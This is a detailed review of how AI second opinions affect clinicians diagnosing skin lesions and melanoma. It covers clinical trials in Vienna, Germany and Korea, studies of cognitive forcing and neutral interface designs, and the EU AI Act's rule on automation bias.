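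The claim that experts know when to ignore the AI has weaker support. In the Vienna experiment, faulty advice lowered accuracy in every experience group. Xu makes a similar claim in MIT's article on the skin-photograph experiment, saying that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind. But the physicians in that experiment were so rarely right without AI that it could hardly test this.

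Clinicians' stated trust in an AI is also a poor predictor of how they will use it. Felmingham (2023), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the real-world dermatology setting*, reports that clinicians had high confidence in a diagnostic tool and thought it useful. Partridge cites a study in which dermatologists had similar confidence in an AI, but many still relied on their own decisions. Küper found that trust had only a modest effect on how far dermatologists followed the AI.

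## Studies in clinics with real patients

Few studies have tested AI advice on skin lesions during real appointments, and most of those report clinicians' accuracy but not how often the advice changed their diagnoses. In one Korean study where these changes can be counted, trainee doctors corrected 29 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions and changed 12 right ones to wrong ones.

In a clinic, unlike in a reader study, the clinician can ask about the patient's history, feel the lesion and compare it with the patient's other moles. Melanoma is also rare, time is short, and the clinician can ignore the software. Pham and colleagues point out that early reader studies did not establish how software should fit into an examination, or whether its advice reduces missed cancers and unnecessary procedures.

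Whether an AI or a physician is more accurate can depend on whether the physician has seen the patient. Kim (2022), in *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, cites a study covering 43 types of skin tumour in which an AI made the right diagnosis in 49.5% of cases, compared with 37.7% for dermatologists who worked from images and 68.1% for physicians who had examined the patients. The AI's advice would have helped the dermatologists working from images on average, but it could have misled the physicians who had examined the patients.

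### The Vienna trial

*Applying a decision support system in clinical practice* (Dreiseitl, Binder and colleagues, 2007) describes an early clinical test at the Medical University of Vienna in 2004. Six physicians with up to four years' experience in dermatology examined 511 patients, with two physicians seeing each patient, and made 3,827 lesion evaluations. An expert dermatologist also examined every patient without the software and decided on treatment.

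The physicians chose which lesions to examine with a dermoscopy camera, and a neural network rated each one from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). A second monitor showed the rating as a position on a coloured bar, which was green up to 0.1, yellow up to 0.4 and red above that. The researchers chose these boundaries arbitrarily. Physicians could use or ignore the rating. They did not know exactly how accurate the network was, but they knew from published work that such networks performed about as well as experts.

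The report gives how often the physicians' diagnoses matched the rating, but not how often they looked at the second monitor. In the 3,021 evaluations with complete records, they diagnosed 59 of the 140 lesions rated red as malignant (42%) and 2,734 of the other 2,881 as benign (95%). The report mentions no diagnosis recorded before the rating appeared, so these figures cannot show how many matches the software caused or how many correct diagnoses it led physicians to change.

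The physicians rejected most red ratings and were probably right to do so. Only 27 of the 458 patients with complete records had a melanoma. Two physicians saw each patient, so there were probably just over 50 examinations of a melanoma. Even if the program had rated all of those red, more than 80 of the 140 red ratings would have been false alarms.

Dreiseitl and colleagues also converted the ratings to yes/no answers, using the cut-off that best combined sensitivity and specificity:

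| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 2,441 | 104 |
| **Program wrong** | 410 | 66 |

When the physician and the AI disagreed in the Vienna study, the physician was right in 410 of 514 cases (80%). A physician who always deferred to the AI would have made almost three times as many mistakes. In the reader experiment by Maron and colleagues, however, the AI was right in nearly three-quarters of disagreements.

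The physicians and the program were both wrong in 66 evaluations, including five of melanomas. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27. Some lesions were probably hard for both, but physicians may also have made some of these errors because they followed the program.

An alarm is also less likely to be correct when melanoma is rare. At the same cut-off, the program had 75% sensitivity and 84% specificity. In a reader study with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, about 82% of its alarms would be correct. In the Vienna trial, it would have raised roughly 40 true alarms and 460 false ones, so only about 8% would have been correct.

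### Why the program did worse in the clinic

The program's AUC was 0.94 in laboratory tests but 0.87 in the clinic. The AUC is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dreiseitl and colleagues suggest that the AUC fell because the cameras were not calibrated, which affects colour, and because inexperienced physicians may have chosen different lesions from those that experts had photographed to train the program.

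The program also gave inconsistent ratings. Both physicians examined 786 of the lesions, and most of these got low ratings both times. But when one physician's image was rated above 0.8, the other's was too only about 70% of the time. The researchers think differences in the camera's angle and pressure on the skin were responsible. Taking a second image may therefore help a clinician decide how much weight to give a red rating.

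The physicians missed three more melanomas because they never chose to examine them, so the program never rated them.

The trial cannot show whether the software helped, because the same physicians did not also work without it. The three reports of the trial also give different results for physicians with the software and the expert without it:

| Report | Physicians with software: sensitivity / specificity | Expert alone: sensitivity / specificity |
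|---|---|---|
| 2006 abstract | 84% / 80% | 96% / 66% |
| 2007 paper | 85% / 95% | 97% / 93% |
| 2009 article | 72% / 82% | 96% / 72% |

Dreiseitl, Binder and Kittler's 2006 abstract, *Investigating the Benefits of Decision Support Systems*, gives preliminary figures. The 2009 article, *Computer versus human diagnosis of melanoma*, appears to count patients instead of lesions. Counting patients tends to lower specificity, because a false alarm on any one mole counts the whole patient as a false positive. In all three reports, the expert recognised more melanomas than the less experienced physicians did with the software. The 2006 abstract attributes the gap to different decision thresholds, with the expert readier to call a lesion malignant.

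### The 2026 review of prospective studies

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists. All the studies collected data from patients as they came to the clinic. The review's averages for dermatologists and AI are almost identical, but only one study measured the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with AI.

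| | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 9 | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| AI alone | 5 | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 1 | 100% (given as 91.9% in the abstract) | 83.7% |

The abstract's sensitivity figure of 91.9% appears to be a mistake. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' chart of individual results shows that dermatologists with AI recognised all 38 melanomas and 159 of 190 nevi, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 83.7% and a balanced accuracy of 91.9%. The original study also reports a sensitivity of 100%.

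The averages for the other two groups combine widely different results. Dermatologists' sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% and the AI's from 16.4% to 100%. In one study, one program recognised 28 of 55 melanomas and another recognised nine, while expert dermatologists recognised 34. The review also gave every result equal weight, so a study with 26 melanomas counted as much as one with 653.

Nine of the 11 studies included only lesions that already looked suspicious or were of a particular type, such as pigmented lesions, so they left out many of the harmless spots common in an ordinary clinic. In one study, the AI's answer could take about an hour, too long for most consultations.

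We can also learn little about second opinions from the results for AI alone. Four of the ten results in that group come from DERM, a program that can work without a dermatologist. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 18 trusts in England's National Health Service now use DERM to discharge patients with harmless lesions. A dermatologist who sees one of the remaining patients may already know that the software did not clear the lesion, so even their first look may not be independent.

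Two other studies in the review gave physicians AI advice, but their assisted results did not qualify because the physicians in the Vienna trial were not experts and PROVE-AI reported the dermatologists' assisted results only as an AUC.

### The study behind the assisted figures

The review's only result on AI-assisted diagnosis comes from *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler and colleagues, 2023). At two centres, 22 dermatologists examined patients and found 228 suspicious moles, of which 38 were melanomas. They graded each mole's chance of malignancy from 0 to 1 and chose whether to leave, monitor or remove it. They then received the AI's score and were asked to reassess the mole.

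| | Dermatologists alone | AI alone | Dermatologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised (of 38) | 32 | 31 | 38 |
| Nevi recognised (of 190) | 137 | 169 | 159 |
| Nevi chosen for removal (of 190) | 104 | – | 84 |

The dermatologists corrected their diagnoses of all six melanomas they had missed. Their final diagnoses were also right for the seven melanomas that the AI had scored as benign, so they kept every correct melanoma diagnosis. For nevi, correct diagnoses rose by a net 22, but the study's abstract does not include the number of correct diagnoses that the dermatologists changed to wrong ones.

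The AI alone gave slightly more correct answers than the dermatologists with AI, 200 against 197, but it missed seven melanomas and they missed none. This is a better result than in most of the reader experiments, where people working with AI usually did much worse than the AI alone. With AI, the dermatologists' sensitivity rose by 15.8 percentage points and their specificity by 11.6, compared with 6.3 and 4.6 in the reader studies pooled by Krakowski and colleagues.

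The AI's reassurance changed diagnoses more than treatment. The number of nevi dermatologists graded as malignant fell by 42%, from 53 to 31, but the number they chose to remove fell by only 19%. Even with the AI's score, they planned to remove at least 53 nevi they had graded as benign. This fits what dermatologists said about benign AI answers in the surveys and interviews described earlier.

The study is small, and its confidence interval for sensitivity (90.8% to 100%) means the true miss rate could be as high as about one melanoma in 11. Dermatologists with less than five years' experience examined three-quarters of the lesions. No comparison group reassessed its lesions without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from asking the dermatologists to look again. That request is also part of the workflow. These dermatologists had to return to their first answer and decide whether to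 keep it, whereas the Vienna physicians could disregard the program.

### Trainee doctors in Korea

Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, compared taking a second look with AI to taking one without it. Trainees at two Korean hospitals examined patients with suspicious growths and recorded up to three diagnoses. In 144 cases, they then uploaded a photograph, saw the AI's top three diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could revise their answers. In another 141 cases, they reviewed the photographs without AI and answered again.

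The share of cases in which the leading diagnosis was right rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with AI and from 46.1% to 51.8% without it. The rise without AI could be due to chance, but it suggests that a second look alone might account for up to half of the gain with AI. The groups were not fully comparable because interns, the least experienced trainees, handled more of the cases with AI.

After seeing the AI's suggestions, trainees changed their leading diagnosis in 41 cases, to a correct one in 29 and a wrong one in 12. Correct diagnoses rose by 17, from 67 to 84, so all 12 wrong changes replaced a correct diagnosis. Trainees therefore fixed 29 of their 77 mistakes (38%) and gave up 12 of their 67 correct diagnoses (18%). Those 12 cases were 8% of the total, about twice the share in the experiment by Maron and colleagues.

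The overall gain did not extend to recognising cancer. Judged by their leading diagnosis, trainees recognised 18 of 23 cancers before seeing the AI's answer and 17 after. None of these cancers was a melanoma. Trainees labelled seven more benign growths correctly after seeing the AI's answer.

The AI's leading diagnosis was malignant for only 12 of these 23 cancers, but its malignancy score rated 22 of them as medium or high risk. Kim and colleagues explain that the training data contained many benign images, which pushed the leading diagnosis towards benign conditions. A screen that emphasised the leading diagnosis could therefore reassure a clinician about a cancer that the malignancy score had flagged. Emphasising the score would risk false alarms, because it also rated about 40% of the benign growths as medium or high risk.

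### A randomised trial

In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 576 cases at one Korean hospital to be examined with or without AI. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 review, describes this as the only randomised trial it covers of AI support for diagnosing skin growths.

Four interns and four dermatology residents took part. Their leading diagnosis was right in 53.9% of cases with AI and 43.8% without. Nearly all of the improvement came from the interns, who scored 54.7% with AI and 30.7% without. The residents' results did not differ significantly with and without AI.

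According to Kim's thesis, trainees in the AI group recorded their diagnoses, uploaded one to three photographs, and answered again after seeing five suggested diagnoses and a malignancy score. They could not use dermoscopy, and only eight of the lesions were melanomas. The results therefore apply more to trainees diagnosing varied growths than to dermatologists judging moles.

The trial also found that trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2% when the AI's three leading suggestions were all wrong. According to the thesis, this happened in about 80 of the 295 cases with AI. If the drop is in percentage points, that is a net loss of about ten correct diagnoses. Many of the AI's errors were probably unavoidable, because its training did not include 30 of the 83 conditions in the trial.

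The thesis, whose figures differ slightly from those in the journal article, reports no significant difference between the groups in recognising malignancy. Among trainees who listed up to three diagnoses, sensitivity was 84.2% with AI and 75.6% without. The trial included so few cancers that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

### When the answer appeared and what clinicians gave up

| Study | When clinicians saw the AI's answer | First diagnosis recorded? | Right diagnoses given up |
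|---|---|---|---|
| Dreiseitl and colleagues | During the examination, on a second monitor | Not reported | Cannot be counted |
| Winkler and colleagues | After grading the lesion | Yes | None for melanomas; not reported for nevi |
| Kim and colleagues | After listing diagnoses | Yes | 12 of 67 |
| Han and colleagues | After listing diagnoses | Yes | Not counted separately; accuracy dropped by 12.2% when the AI's top three were wrong |

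The three later studies all used a human-first order, in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In each study, they changed enough answers to become more accurate, which counts against the worry that recording a diagnosis makes clinicians ignore the AI. None of the studies compared human-first with AI-first, so they don't show that human-first works better in a clinic. The Korean results show that recording a diagnosis first does not stop trainees from abandoning it when the AI is wrong.

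### Loss of skill with long use

Some clinicians in Partridge's interviews feared that relying on AI would erode their skills. The clinical studies described here do not test this, because they measured how clinicians performed with the software, not how well they worked alone after months or years of using it.

The randomised trial in Kim's thesis comes closest to showing whether trainees' unaided diagnoses get better or worse after they use AI, but it measured only how the benefit of the advice changed. AI advice did not improve the accuracy of trainees' leading diagnosis in their first ten cases, but improved it by up to 22 percentage points in later ones. The trainees may have learned when to trust the program, or become more willing to follow it.

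If clinicians lost skill, their agreement with the AI's second opinion would also become less reliable. In the earlier example with independent errors, about 4% of agreements were wrong. If the clinician's unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and the AI's stayed the same, that share would rise to 7%.

A human-first workflow gives clinicians regular practice at diagnosing alone, which might help preserve their skill. A clinic could also check for a decline by comparing their recorded first diagnoses with pathology results from year to year. But clinicians biopsy few of the lesions they consider benign, and the mix of patients can change, so a fairer test would have them diagnose comparable sets of stored images without AI, before the software is introduced and at intervals afterwards. Testing clinicians who don't use the software as well would help separate its effect from other changes.

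## Interface features meant to reduce anchoring

Designers have proposed several features to keep an AI's answer from dominating a clinician's judgement. Researchers have tried some of them with dermatologists, but the most direct experiments involved lay people choosing food or judging house prices. In those experiments, interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice.

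| Feature | Main evidence | Status for dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician records a first answer | Dermatologists did this in reader and clinic studies, but other groups took part in the comparisons of order | Partly tested |
| Advice appears on request or after a delay | Lay people choosing food | Inference |
| Several diagnoses with probabilities | Dermatologists and other readers in the Vienna experiment | Tested for accuracy, not for anchoring |
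| Evidence for and against each diagnosis | Lay people judging house prices | Mostly inference |
| Neutral layout | Indirect signs from X-rays and eye images | Inference |
| A prompt to look again after disagreement | Dermatologists who reassessed every mole, and physicians with written cases | Partly tested |
| Sampled checks of agreements | Arithmetic | Inference |

### Steps that make people think first

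Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes a person stop and think before accepting an answer. Doctors used the idea before AI, for example by working through a checklist or having to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argue that people rarely check each suggestion, because checking takes effort, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of how good it is.

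In their experiment, 199 people recruited through a crowd-work website looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it and some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

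- **On request:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient to remove. The figures for meals where the AI was right are inferred from the other two rows.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
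|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (inferred) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately scored 41 percentage points lower than those who had no AI. The forcing designs reduced this gap to 22 points, which is still large.

The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but fell about five points on the rest, which nearly cancelled the gain. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, forcing would lower average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile in a skin clinic, where missing a few melanomas matters more than average accuracy.

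Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues also rated the designs on a five-point scale. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but chance could explain both differences. Across all the designs, the participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to be those who liked and trusted the system least.

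Satisfaction fell more clearly among people who enjoy demanding mental tasks. Their liking fell from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust from 3.89 to 3.56. They also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals on which they got both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one a dermatology screen should use. They would have different drawbacks in a clinic. A 30-second wait for each of 20 moles would add ten minutes to an appointment. Showing the advice only when the dermatologist presses a button avoids this delay, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. But a dermatologist who is confident and wrong sees no reason to press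 it. Only the update design records what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

Later results suggest that the update design can reduce the AI's influence on experts too much. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted.

### Several diagnoses in place of one verdict

A list of diagnoses with probabilities shows the clinician alternatives to the AI's first choice. Even so, participants in the Vienna experiment who changed their minds nearly always switched to that first choice.

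The list need not include every diagnosis. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* presents a mock-up with seven possible skin diagnoses that highlights only the likely ones. The designer must decide what counts as likely. With a 10% cut-off, the screen for the mole with the blue-grey edge would highlight nevus at 55% and melanoma at 35%. If melanoma scored 8%, the cut-off would hide it, although many clinicians would want to know about a risk that high. A lower cut-off for dangerous diagnoses would avoid this.

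Le and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to choose the list. This method uses past cases to set the cut-off so that the list includes the right diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The list gets longer when the program is less certain, so clinicians can partly gauge the program's confidence from the length. However, the 95% is usually an average over all lesions. If 5% of lesions were melanomas, the program could leave melanoma off the list every time it was the right diagnosis and still meet the target. A skin clinic would need to set a separate target for melanomas.

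### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

EvaSkan, the skin-cancer tool from *Visual Evaluative AI* described earlier, has a hypothesis-driven interface. The user picks a diagnosis and sees the evidence for and against it, but gets no recommendation. This is meant to help people test their own ideas instead of reacting to the AI's.

In the skin-cancer study built around this tool, participants judge eight images with this screen and eight with a screen that recommends a diagnosis. They rate the likelihood of each of the seven diagnoses from 0 to 100.

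Le and colleagues tested how this approach affects decisions in a separate experiment with 302 lay people. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence, which Le and colleagues treat as a form of cognitive forcing. The hypothesis-driven group saw evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without a prediction.

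| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence with prediction hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person assigns to an answer being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. People score better when they are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones.

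Hiding the prediction made people agree with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. It did not help them tell good advice from bad, as their agreement was only about five points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Many participants wrote that they ignored the evidence because they could not see which price it supported. With evidence on every option, agreement was 22 points higher when the AI was right, compared with eight points for people who saw the prediction. This is the best sign in these experiments that an interface can help people judge advice rather than just change how willing they are to follow it.

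The advantage may not carry over to a more accurate AI. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, the hypothesis-driven group agreed with the AI 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong and 6.6 points less often when it was right. At these rates, the hypothesis-driven group could give more right answers than the other group only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. The classifiers in the melanoma experiments were right about 80% of the time.

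Misleading evidence also remained a problem. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. The price was high, but every participant who saw this evidence chose medium. If EvaSkan failed to detect the blue-grey area on a mole, its evidence could favour "nevus" in the same way, and the clinician would feel they had reached the diagnosis independently.

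There is another difficulty with showing evidence for skin cancer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that blue-grey areas appear in 30% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. Seeing one multiplies the odds of melanoma by six:

odds after = odds before × (30% / 5%)

A lesion with a blue-grey area has an 86% chance of being a melanoma in a test set where half of the lesions are melanomas, but a 24% chance in a clinic where 5% are, even though the evidence on the screen is the same. Le and colleagues note that adding up the evidence identifies the best diagnosis only if all the diagnoses were equally likely beforehand. A clinic's screen should therefore also show how common each diagnosis is there.

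Adding up evidence can also mean counting the same thing more than once. Three of the seven features in the skin-cancer study are kinds of irregular pigmentation, so one dark patch might appear as three separate reasons to suspect melanoma.

The evidence clinicians see also depends on which diagnoses they select. According to the instructions in *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, participants do not need to look at all seven diagnoses. A clinician who selects only "nevus" will see the evidence against it, but not how well melanoma fits. The program could also prompt the clinician to open the most dangerous plausible diagnosis, but this would hint at what the AI had found.

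The prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* shows evidence in blue if the user has confirmed it and in grey if only the AI has reported it. Users can also remove evidence or move it from one side to the other. The colours could remind clinicians that they have not yet looked for a feature, though confirming a feature does not show that it is important.

### Neutral layout

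A neutral layout shows all the diagnoses, including the clinician's own, in the same type size and colour. They appear in a fixed order, and none is preselected.

No experiment described here tested these details alone with dermatologists, so the case for a neutral layout is an inference. The clearest support is that red triangles influenced the veterinary radiologists, especially those who saw them from the start.

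*If I Had All the Time in the World* found signs of a similar effect at a Danish eye hospital. The hospital's software looks for two signs of diabetic eye disease and colours each image of the retina green, yellow or red according to how many it finds. The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them work. When all of a patient's images were green, the time the ophthalmologists spent on each image fell from about 15 seconds to five. One doctor said the colours mattered only when they were all green, and was unsure what determined each colour.

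Healthy images take less time to read anyway, so the colours may not explain the whole difference. Green meant only that the software had found neither of its two signs. One ophthalmologist recalled a large tumour on an image that the software had labelled green. In a skin-lesion interface, a green "no melanoma detected" label could similarly reassure a clinician about a lesion that is another kind of cancer.

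Physicians do not always follow an alarm colour. In the 2004 Vienna trial, they diagnosed as malignant only 42% of the lesions that the program rated red. The trial did not compare the colour display with a plain one, so the colour may still have had some influence.

Preselecting the AI's diagnosis also prevents the clinic from using its records to estimate how often clinicians and the AI agree independently. If a clinician clicks "confirm", the record will show agreement whether or not the clinician examined the mole.

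In the skin-photograph experiment, the effect of the AI's advice on lay people's accuracy depended more on whether the advice was right than on how it was displayed. For any one display, the effect differed by at least 23 points between right and wrong advice, while changing the display altered it by at most 6.5 points. Xu, the lead author, told MIT that how a recommendation is presented matters as much as whether it is correct, but these results do not support a comparison that strong. However, all four displays showed the AI's answer openly, so the experiment did not test how much a neutral layout could change.

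Making the AI's answer less prominent could also lead clinicians to ignore it. Küper's experiment used a nearly neutral layout, with the AI's rating shown on a slider like the dermatologist's own. The dermatologists still rejected most of the available corrections, though the layout may not have been the cause. A screen that treats all answers alike therefore needs a way to highlight important disagreements.

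### What ophthalmologists thought of three remedies

The Danish researchers designed the prototype mentioned earlier, which six ophthalmologists reviewed, to counter the effect of these coloured labels. It hid the labels until the doctor had assessed the images. What happened next depended on the two answers:

| Doctor's finding | AI's finding | What the prototype did |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Asked the doctor for reasons, then showed the AI's assessment |
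| Abnormal | Nothing | Asked the doctor for reasons, then reported that the AI had found nothing |
| Nothing | Abnormal | Showed the AI's assessment and let the doctor reconsider |
| Nothing | Nothing | Showed a banner reporting that the AI had found nothing |

The doctors' objection about time reflects the hospital's promise of same-day results and the hour that the ophthalmologist on duty has to assess each patient's images. One doctor said that she could take a shortcut through the images if they had labels from the start, but would otherwise have to analyse each one afresh. The study's title comes from her remark that analysing them afresh would be the best way to work if she had all the time in the world.

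The observed times give a rough idea of how much longer the review would take. Each patient has ten images, so spending 15 seconds on each instead of five would add 100 seconds per patient. For 36 patients whose images were all green, that would add an hour.

Three of the six doctors doubted that the measures would make them more accurate, mostly because they thought they were already as accurate as they could be. The other three expected to become more accurate but slower. One thought that using the measures occasionally would help doctors "not fall asleep completely". The study recorded the doctors' opinions but did not measure their accuracy.

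Four doctors thought the most useful measure was showing them the AI's finding after they had found nothing, though it was also the measure that made them feel corrected. One sceptic compared the software to a janitor lecturing an executive, but said he would accept correction from a system as capable as he was. Asking doctors to write down their reasons was less popular, because they already describe their findings in the patient's record.

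The prototype prompts doctors for reasons when they find something abnormal but not when they find nothing, a weakness the doctors did not mention. If both the doctor and the AI miss a disease, the doctor sees a reassuring banner, which the researchers included because doctors had said that agreement with the AI comforted them. A skin-cancer tool with the same design would reassure dermatologists in the cases where a missed melanoma is hardest to discover.

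The researchers recommend subtler measures that appear periodically rather than for every case. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. A dermatologist could enter a quick first answer for every lesion and face a longer interruption only when that answer conflicts with the AI's in a way that affects treatment.

### Prompts to look again and checks of agreement

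A prompt to reconsider would tell clinicians that their diagnosis conflicts with the AI's, direct them back to the image and let them keep or change their answer. The closest tests are the clinical study by Winkler and colleagues and the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians had to reconsider their first answers and became more accurate. Neither study compared AI advice shown with such a prompt to the same advice shown without it.

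To decide when to show the prompt, the program should compare the AI's estimate of risk with what the clinician plans to do. If it compared only the names of the diagnoses, it would find no conflict when the clinician answered "nevus" and the AI gave nevus 55% and melanoma 35%. But a 35% chance of melanoma is a strong reason not to leave the mole in place. The program should also prompt sparingly, because clinicians can get used to false alarms.

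If the software prompts clinicians only when the AI disagrees with them, they can infer from the absence of a prompt that it agrees. The software could also sometimes prompt a second look at a mole that both the clinician and the AI had judged benign, without revealing the AI's answer. A prompt would then be a less reliable sign that the AI disagreed.

A prompt would still be a fairly strong sign of disagreement, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, checking one agreement in ten would add only 71 prompts to the 290 from disagreements. Clinicians could guess that most prompts came from disagreements, and about 80% would.

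### One mole on two screens

In this example, equally skilled clinicians at two clinics assess the mole with the blue-grey edge, which the AI again scores at 55% for nevus, 35% for melanoma and 38% for all malignant and precancerous diagnoses combined. One clinic uses an AI-first screen that shows "SUSPICIOUS" in large red letters whenever the combined score is above 30%. The other uses a human-first screen with a neutral layout and a prompt.

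| Step | AI-first, one red verdict | Human-first, neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the image | **Knows:** the AI suspects something, but not what or how strongly. **Possible error:** accepting the verdict without checking it. | **Knows:** the patient's history and what the mole looks like. **Possible error:** settling on "nevus" at first glance. |
| Examining the mole | **Knows:** there is a blue-grey edge, found while looking for the cause of the alarm. **Possible error:** treating a harmless mark as a sign of cancer. | **Knows:** there is an even pigment network. **Possible error:** stopping there and missing the edge. |
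| Recording an answer | **Knows:** nothing new, and chooses a biopsy. **Possible error:** counting the AI's verdict as independent support. | **Knows:** nothing new, and records "nevus, leave in place". **Possible error:** becoming attached to this answer. |
| Seeing the AI's full answer | The screen has nothing more to show. | **Knows:** the AI gives nevus 55% and melanoma 35%. **Possible error:** reading the AI's first choice as confirmation. |
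| Looking again | The screen does not ask for this. | **Knows:** the AI's estimate conflicts with leaving the mole, and now sees the edge. **Possible error:** defending the first answer anyway. |

If the mole is a melanoma, the red verdict leads to the right decision faster. The human-first clinician reaches the same decision only by responding to the prompt. If the mole is harmless, both clinicians may order an unnecessary biopsy, although a biopsy is reasonable at this level of risk.

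Suppose the first clinic's supplier now raises the threshold to 40% to reduce false alarms. The mole and the AI's scores are the same, but the screen now shows "LOW RISK" in green. The clinician, already reassured, sees the even network and may send the patient home with a melanoma. The neutral screen stays the same, as long as its prompt depends on the melanoma estimate and not on the supplier's threshold.

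This comparison is a reasoned example, not an experimental result. It assumes that the clinician notices the edge on the second look, which is the step that most needs testing with dermatologists.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design and provide high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or override it. High-risk systems include medical devices that need certification by an outside body, as most diagnostic software for skin lesions does.

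The article does not require a human-first order, a neutral layout or any other particular feature. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but awareness alone may do little. *If I Had All the Time in the World* cites a controlled trial in which teaching medical students about cognitive forcing did not reduce their diagnostic errors. It also cites criticism that studies of such teaching are often too unlike real clinical work to settle whether it helps.

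Article 14 also has no specific provision for clinicians who ignore correct advice. An interface could satisfy the rule on over-reliance and still leave clinicians as unresponsive to advice as the dermatologists in Küper's experiment.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers need to check which date is in force.
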